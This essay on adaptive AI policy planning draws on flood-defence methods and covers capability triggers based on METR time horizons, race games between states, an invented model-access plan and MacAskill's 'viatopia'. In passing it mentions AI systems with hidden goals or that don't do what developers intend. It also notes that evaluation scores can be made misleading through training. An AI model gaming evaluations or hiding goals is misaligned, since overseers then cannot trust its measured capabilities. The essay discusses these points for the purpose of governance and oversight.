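In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring and lending. According to the National Law Review, the duties due in August 2026 will now start in December 2027, and those due in August 2027 will start in August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because technical standards and other support weren't ready. Planners on the Thames faced the same problem, but they kept their 2070 deadline and started earlier.

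An American framework was even easier to change because it was an executive order, which a president can update quickly but a successor can cancel as quickly. President Biden's order on AI safety, issued in October 2023, included reporting requirements for developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### How early the trigger has to be

The calculation for the Dutch district assumed that the sea rises by the same amount each year. Some measures of AI capability have grown exponentially, so a government has to count doublings instead. If an indicator doubles every *D* months and the response takes *L* months,

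*trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/D)*

One such indicator is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, close to the recent trend, and a government needs 12 months to pass a rule and put it into force. The horizon doubles three times in that period, so the trigger has to be one eighth of the danger level. If the danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the government has to start when the horizon reaches 20 hours.

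In May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. A government relying on them could therefore miss the trigger even if it checked every day. The 160 hours are only an assumption, since nobody knows how long a task a model must manage before it becomes dangerous, and the answer probably differs between hacking and biology. The trigger also depends on the speed of progress and of government:

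| Time to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |

The last entry is so low that a trigger would be pointless, because a government that needs two years to respond to something that doubles every two months has to act before it has any useful warning.

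Misjudging where the danger begins matters less than it seems to, and less than misjudging the doubling time. If the danger begins at 80 hours instead of 160, the government loses one doubling, or four months. If task length doubles every two months instead of the expected four, the government will still start at 20 hours, as planned, but its rule will take effect when models can do tasks of 1,280 hours.

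A trigger has to allow for the time between checks as well as the response time, because an indicator can pass its trigger the day after a reading. With Xavier's six-monthly review and a 12-month response, the safe trigger falls from 20 hours to about 7 hours. A five-year cycle, like the Environment Agency's for its Thames indicators, would span 15 doublings, enough for a one-hour horizon to grow to almost four years of continuous work.

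Governments can gain time by preparing before the trigger, as the Dutch district did when it bought land early. If drafting the rule, hiring inspectors and agreeing on test methods in advance cuts the response from 12 months to six, officials can wait until models reach 57 hours to start it. Better tests would also help. Until they exist, a government could use the limit of reliable measurement, 16 hours, as the trigger. At a four-month doubling time, models would take about 13 months to get from 16 hours to 160, so a 12-month response would finish with just over a month to spare.

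This trigger would produce some false alarms. Xavier cites OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress, and the OECD does not assign them probabilities. A government that imposed severe restrictions at 16 hours would regret it if progress then stopped. It would do better to spend money on preparation at 16 hours and require a later reading before imposing the restrictions.

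### Does the method transfer?

Water planners have several advantages over AI regulators. One is that hydrologists can model a river well enough to estimate how a lower flow would affect a reservoir. There is no comparable model for estimating how a change in AI policy would affect companies, states and the public.

But RAND's 2003 study got useful results from a crude model, and DAPP planners sometimes rely on expert judgement instead of a model. Crisis exercises can help too, because people supply the reactions that a programmer would have to guess. Six runs are too few to estimate how often anything would happen, but they can show which facts a decision depends on. In the AGI exercise, recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had.

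Indicators are a harder problem because an AI developer can choose easy tests or train a model in ways that make a particular score misleading, whereas a dike manager can't influence the tide level that a gauge records. Mengesha recommends adding signposts outside the companies, including measures of harm to society. Xavier suggests watching media reports of incidents as an early warning, though coverage varies with what journalists find interesting. Computing power is a physical quantity and harder to disguise, but it is a poor guide to capability. A regulator could use all of these indicators and investigate when they conflict. Water planners also use some indicators that people could influence, such as the opinion surveys included in the thresholds at Hawke's Bay.

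The Environment Agency can enforce the upkeep of most of London's flood walls, but no authority has similar power over AI developers worldwide. Mengesha thinks global agreement is unrealistic for now and would start with national registries, agreements between two countries, or groups of companies, using compatible procedures so that they can join up later. The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain disease threats within a fixed time, are a precedent for international triggers, but countries' ability to meet their obligations has lagged behind their promises. The Colorado River states have had a shared framework since 1922 and are still in court over who should take the loss.

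Governments also have less time to correct mistakes with AI. A town may have decades to raise a flood wall that it built too low, whereas a government that misjudges a model may have months. Participants in the AGI exercise who wanted the most aggressive response recognised that officials would have to bypass normal procedures. Governments can reduce the problem by choosing first steps that they can reverse. For example, a company can cancel a user's account within minutes, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) after people have downloaded them. Publishing weights therefore calls for more caution than offering access through accounts.

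### Rivals respond to policy

Announcing an AI policy can change how rival countries behave, whereas the sea doesn't rise faster when the Dutch announce a new dike. If one country announces that it will slow down when its models reach a certain level, a rival may speed up, conceal its progress or try to provoke a false alarm. A plan can therefore fail if it doesn't account for the reactions it provokes.

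Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses mathematical games to study this. Root's later versions add accumulating risks, such as misuse or AI systems that don't do what their developers intend, and find that these could create conditions for cooperation. An invented game shows how. Two countries each choose to race or to hold back:

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
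|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shared risk | 3 each | Racer 5, other 0 | 1 each |
| If any racing costs both countries 3 | 3 each | Racer 2, other −3 | −2 each |

Without the shared risk, racing is better for each country whatever the other does. With it, a country does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (3 rather than 2), and by racing if it expects the other to race (−2 rather than −3). So both countries may want restraint and still race because neither trusts the other. Inspections could change this outcome, as could a registry of each side's intended responses, if the filings were believable.

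Game theory doesn't settle what a real government would do, because the payoffs are disputed. In the AGI exercise, participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were in effect assuming the version of the game without enough shared risk, and they recommended more aggressive action.

Under a proposal known as MAIM, from Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang, states would deter one another from a dangerous bid for superintelligence by threatening to attack or sabotage the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is the easiest of these to adopt, because a hospital with good backups is safer even if a rival state keeps none of its promises. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy doesn't depend on a rival's promises either, although the rival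 could still mistake preparations against its weapons for preparations to attack.

Military planners have already had to plan against opponents who respond. Around the end of the Cold War, RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions that a strategy relies on, choose signposts that would show an assumption failing, and prepare some actions to help the assumption hold and others in case it fails. For example, an AI strategy might assume that a rival is a year behind. The government could protect that lead by improving security at its own laboratories, and prepare for losing it.

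This precedent shows that adaptive planning can account for opponents, but not that it improves results against them. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes policymakers who had to revise their strategies hastily as events unfolded, and recommends debating the competing AI strategies before that happens again.

### An illustration: access to the most capable models

A government could use DAPP to decide who may use the most capable AI models. The policy and all the numbers below are invented.

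The *objective* is to prevent ordinary users from using a model to break into well-defended computer networks. Independent testers pose as ordinary users, and the policy fails if more than 1 in 1,000 of their attempts succeed. The *signpost* is the longest attack that a model with its safeguards switched off can complete in half of its attempts. The attack's length is measured in the hours of work it would take a skilled person, and it doubles every four months.

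| Who has access | Meets the objective up to | Time to prepare the next measure | Trigger for starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with monitoring | 40 hours | 4 months | 20 hours |
| Vetted security staff; others get a limited version | 160 hours | 8 months | 40 hours |
| Vetted organisations only | 640 hours | 12 months | 80 hours |
| Nobody outside the developer, until defences improve | Not known | – | – |

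The government reaches the three triggers within eight months. At 80 hours, it has to start preparing for the last measure while the third is still four months from taking effect. A parliament is unlikely to pass three separate laws that quickly, so the *first step* is a single law that authorises all the measures and ties them to the triggers, together with money for independent testers. The triggers apply until parliament revises them.

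The law also temporarily forbids developers to publish the weights of models above 20 hours, because publishing them would rule out every other route on the map. This ban is probably the most contested part of the law. Researchers and small companies use downloadable models to check safety claims and to avoid depending on a few large suppliers, so the government would need to offer them supervised access.

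As a second signpost, testers measure the best rival model that anyone can download, including foreign ones. If it can complete attacks half as long as those the best restricted model can complete, it is only about four months behind, and withholding the restricted model from the public gains little time. The *alternative* route is then to spend more on fixing software flaws, backing up essential services and giving defenders early access.

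The government also needs a rule for relaxing the restrictions. If networks become harder to attack and testers using the full model stay below 1 success in 1,000 for two quarters in a row, the regulator must reopen access or publish its reasons for refusing. If a developer refuses to give testers access, or the tests can no longer produce reliable results, the regulator treats the next trigger as reached, which gives developers a reason to help build harder tests.

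## Viatopia as a goal for civilization

A government can write a measurable objective for access to AI models because that policy deals with one danger at a time. MacAskill wants viatopia to guide decisions about many dangers and benefits together. Several of the world's biggest companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in every domain. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, MacAskill complains that almost nobody has described a good society to aim for afterwards.

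### A definition and a list

The essay introduces viatopia as a society on track for a near-best future. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the definition precise in a footnote:

*expected value of the society ≥ 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome*

An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, so people who think a dictator's good results can't make up for how he took power can count his rise to power against the outcome. The "best feasible" outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would give.

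This definition allows a high risk of extinction. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible outcome scores 100, a society with a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of extinction has an expected value of 55 and is a viatopia, while a society certain to reach 45 is not. MacAskill offers a second version for people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, so the first society would not qualify.

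Nobody can consult the ideal observer, who would also have to compare whole histories that people today can't judge reliably. In practice, decision-makers would have to use MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might contain, which he calls provisional. The first part adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want:

| Useful whatever a society aims for | Helps a society choose its aims well |
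|---|---|
| Material abundance | A wide variety of futures still possible |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | People able and willing to reflect on their values |
| Ability to coordinate and avoid war | Debates in which better arguments win over time |
| Ability to gain from trade | Decisions that help people realise what they value |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this |

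The list includes all three kinds of open-ended goal. Abundance is a direction, very low risk is a standard with no numerical threshold, and keeping many futures possible is a process goal.

### The case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper, whose "piecemeal engineering" MacAskill treats as an earlier form of protopia, had a rule for setting priorities, though MacAskill's main objection to protopia is that it can't set them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper told reformers to fight the greatest and most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. He thought people could agree that hunger is bad more easily than they could agree on what an ideal society would look like, and that rulers set on an ideal end up using force against those who disagree. Small reforms also let a government learn from its mistakes, because if it rebuilds everything at once,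 nobody can tell which change caused which result.

Kelly's protopia gives less guidance. He describes a world that gets slightly better each year, in which new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. A net gain of 1% a year would compound to a doubling in 70 years, but knowing this doesn't help anyone choose which problem to work on first.

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps. He argued that officials can't list all their values and options, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. People with different values can then agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good.

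MacAskill says society can't muddle through this time, because the change is too large and too fast. Yehezkel Dror made a similar point in a 1964 reply to Lindblom, arguing that muddling through works only while present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Superintelligence would change both the problems and the means.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can judge which of two societies is more just without knowing what a perfectly just one would be, as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. If he is right, protopians can rank their options without an ideal.

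Gerald Gaus, another philosopher, pointed out the limits of this approach in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). A series of local improvements can lead away from a much better but more distant society. Suppose a town scores 50 for transport. Widening its roads would raise the score to 60, and more road schemes could bring it to 65. A railway would lower it to 40 during ten years of construction and then raise it to 90. A town that accepts only immediate improvements will keep widening roads, and people will build suburbs that no railway could serve.

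Sen could reply that the town only has to compare 65 with 90, which doesn't require knowing the best possible score. But the town has to trust the figure of 90, and Gaus also argued that people understand societies like their own much better than distant ones. He therefore favoured an open society in which people with different views explore different possibilities, rather than one pursuing an ideal. This is close to what MacAskill wants from a viatopia.

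### Which decisions would differ?

A forum reader called Simon pointed out that protopians probably also work for the goods on MacAskill's list, and asked for examples where the two approaches recommend different actions. MacAskill gave some in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded. When Wiblin asked whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea, MacAskill accepted that it was mainly a framework for organising people's thinking, but said it led to different recommendations.

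MacAskill suggested that a utopian might build an AI that follows one favourite moral theory and hand over control to it. A protopian might see 100 million people dying every year (the true figure is nearer 60 million) and conclude that society should get to superintelligence as fast as possible. Someone aiming for viatopia would care more about not locking in a bad future, even if that delayed some benefits. Wiblin objected that the risk of AI soon killing everyone is also a near-term problem. MacAskill replied that this danger is harder to evaluate, and that protopia offers no way to judge which problem matters more.

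But Popper's rule does give one. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, so that delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A protopian who thinks the delay would lower that chance by one percentage point should want to slow down, even counting only people alive today.

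The two approaches differ more clearly over futures that nobody alive would find intolerable. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can also shape the long-term future through the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in. Popper would have counted a permanent tyrant as a great evil, since he valued democracy for letting people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. But a rich and contented society might freely settle its values forever and get them wrong. A reformer looking for urgent evils could miss that mistake, whereas MacAskill's list includes preserving options.

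David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, he argued, switching from one goal to the other is useless or even harmful. A partial answer is that people should understand a waystation better because it is closer to the present, and that avoiding war serves many different aims. But people who want a good waystation still disagree about what it would contain. Simon proposed competitive markets, with taxes on harms to third parties. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that markets can work efficiently while billions of people stay poor, and that reducing this poverty would often depend mostly on redistribution.

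Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power. In the interview, MacAskill put the distribution of power first among the questions a description of viatopia has to answer. He favours wide distribution, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and people who gain total power are often worse than average. But he acknowledged that many people who worry about extinction want one or a few powerful actors to guide humanity through the dangerous period. They and MacAskill could both call their preferred society a viatopia, which supports Mathers's objection.

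Wei Dai objected to the items on reflection and debate. He argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most seem to lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that people use moral views partly to compete for status. He thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

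MacAskill's preferred route to a near-best future partly avoids this problem, because it relies on trade between groups that still disagree. For example, people who care most about life on Earth could look after nearby resources, while others create as many happy lives as they can around distant stars. Each group might get 99.99% of what it wants. This works only if no group can take everything, and it works badly if one group can't accept what another does, however far away. Someone who thinks the distant colonies contain terrible suffering would still object to them, even if Earth were well looked after.

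### How long would reflection take?

MacAskill and Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people work out what a good future would be. In 2018 MacAskill suggested it might take 10,000 years. By 2026 he thought it might not take very long with superintelligent help.

Stefan Torges disagrees in *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 Forethought essay. He argues that AI can speed up learning facts but not changes in what people value, which depend on experience. Suppose an AI correctly tells a man that after enough reflection he would give up his desire for revenge. He still has the desire and must decide whether to become someone without it. Torges concludes that reflection could take only months if people handed nearly all of it to AI systems, but he doubts that they should.

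Some people may change their minds faster than Torges expects when they hear a good argument. But if he is broadly right, reflection takes time that better technology can't shorten much, and this affects how safe a viatopia has to be.

### Writing the list as a plan

For each item, planners would ask what objective it sets, how to measure it, what reading should prompt action and what to do first. This table gives tentative answers for three items. The objectives, indicators and triggers are invented.

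| | Low catastrophic risk | Ability to coordinate | Preserved options |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Objective* | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of human extinction | Leading AI states can jointly stop a dangerous training run within 30 days | Later generations can still reverse major decisions |
| *Indicator* | Independent tests of dangerous AI abilities | Time taken in a yearly exercise | Extra cost for latecomers |
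| *Trigger* | A model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus | More than 20 days | More than 20% |
| *First action* | Fund the testers | Prepare ways to verify a halt | Put expiry dates on new global agreements |

To keep risk low, planners can write useful triggers for particular dangers, as AI developers already have. Writing a trigger for total risk is much harder, because planners would have to add up the risks from AI, war and engineered diseases, on which experts disagree widely. A year without extinction is also almost no evidence that total risk was low.

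The right number also depends on how long reflection takes. To have a 90% chance of surviving the period, a society could tolerate these risks:

| Length of reflection | Highest tolerable risk of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 95 |
| 100 years | 1 in 950 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 |

The plan's objective is therefore about right for a century of reflection but far too lax for 10,000 years. Planners can't replace "very low" with a number until somebody decides how long the period of reflection should last.

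Coordination is easier to plan for because governments can practise it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. MacAskill wants governments to track computing power, since inspectors can count a country's chips more easily than they can check what the chips are doing. But an exercise can only show whether officials know how to cooperate, not whether their leaders will do so when they have to give something up. Governments can also coordinate for bad ends, for example when two of them agree to keep everyone else out of a technology.

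Preserving options causes the most trouble. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* makes specific suggestions, including preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date is a trigger that anyone can check, but it doesn't ensure a better agreement. The 2007 Colorado River rules had one, and the states still hadn't agreed on a replacement as the date approached.

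Planners can sometimes measure a single option. In an essay on outer space from Forethought, Jordan Stone and colleagues estimate that a first mover could take the best orbits and lunar sites, raising the cost of a comparable presence for latecomers by $49–73 billion. That increase is roughly 5–7% of a $1 trillion programme, well below the invented trigger.

The Thames planners could reserve land because they knew the two places where London might need a barrier. Someone planning for viatopia has no comparable list of destinations, so she can't tell which options are worth keeping. No indicator can put the option to build on reserved land on the same scale as the freedom to change a constitution or revise a moral view.

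MacAskill's example of keeping options open is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution and set procedures that allowed later debate and change. But the delegates, who gave enslaved people no say in which options stayed open, also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then.

### Would targets and a date help?

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals have specific targets, deadlines and indicators, which viatopia lacks. In 2015 governments adopted 17 goals with 169 targets, most of them due by 2030, and statisticians later agreed on more than 200 indicators.

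In *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and other organisations talk about sustainable development. Changes to laws or budgets were rare. The studies covered only the goals' first few years, and nobody can observe the same countries without the goals, so some effects may have come later or escaped notice.

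Progress towards the targets has been poor. Of those the UN could assess in its 2025 progress report, only 35% were on track or making moderate progress, and 18% had fallen below their 2015 level. These figures don't measure the goals' effect, because a pandemic, wars and debt also held countries back.

The targets make failure visible, and viatopia has no way to do that yet. But the goals are voluntary, and a government that misses a target doesn't have to change its budget or explain which other goal it put first. Adding numbers and a date to MacAskill's list would therefore make it easier to check, but wouldn't require anyone to act on it.

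### Speed up or slow down?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that whether he wants to slow AI down depends on the stage of development. He would slow down or pause once AI systems are doing AI research, because progress could then be both fastest and most dangerous. Researchers would also have better AI assistance by then, and could study models only one generation behind the dangerous ones.

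However, he opposed an immediate ban on new training runs. He argued that the leading companies would stop while less careful ones caught up, and that everyone could keep stockpiling chips, which would make progress even faster once someone broke the ban. He would prefer faster progress in algorithms now, so that AI takes over AI research while the world has fewer chips for it to use. Limiting computing power seemed more promising to him than banning training, though it has some of the same problems. He would start with less demanding measures, such as requiring developers to write a constitution for their AI and to give the government strong evidence that the AI follows it and has no hidden goals.

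MacAskill also suggests a trigger for an international convention. A panel of experts, perhaps including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some sceptics, would declare that an "intelligence explosion" had begun, meaning a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI. Countries would then convene to decide what to do.

This is much more specific than "aim for viatopia", and shows that someone with an open-ended goal can produce a conditional plan. Its weakness is that the trigger leads only to a meeting, as in the delta smelt plan that Judge Wanger rejected. A stronger version would set a temporary limit on training that applies until the convention agrees on something else.

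The plan also needs to define "begun". Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, which suggests that the period MacAskill described may already have started, but one company's statement doesn't commit any other developer or country to slow down. Avi Parrack argued in an October essay for Forethought that the United States could slow frontier AI research and still keep its lead over China, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, not a few months' head start.

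Most of this reasoning depends on beliefs about rivals and chips, and little depends on viatopia. Tristan Katz, another forum reader, thinks the priority is to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and worries that positive visions will distract from that. Katz could accept MacAskill's whole list and still support a ban on new training now, if he thinks the laggards would respect it. Analysts could help with that disagreement by estimating the probability of cheating above which the ban would do more harm than good.

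They can't settle conflicts within the list in the same way. Suppose a single dominant project could enforce a slowdown and keep the chance of extinction to 5%, but would concentrate power so much that the survivors could expect a future worth only 40 out of 100. The expected value of that option is 38. With several independent projects, the chance of extinction is 20%, so the survivors' future must be worth more than 47.5 for that option to be better. Someone who expects 60 will choose several projects, while someone who expects 45 will choose one. Neither can measure these values, and the list includes no rule for how much extra risk is worth taking to keep power distributed.

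MacAskill prefers an arrangement between these two, a coalition of democracies. He thinks it would be safer than a project run by one country, since any one democracy might become authoritarian but they probably wouldn't all do so (Wiblin 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). That lowers the risk of tyranny without requiring every country to agree. A coalition could still shut out the rest of the world, and its members might decide more slowly in an emergency.

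Governments can start building the capacity to check who has the chips and whether a halt has taken place before they resolve all this, because a pause, a later slowdown and a coalition would all require it. A government that builds this capacity and then decides against slowing down will have wasted some money on inspectors' salaries. But if it waits until it wants a slowdown, it may need a year to get inspectors working when the models will be dangerous in six months.
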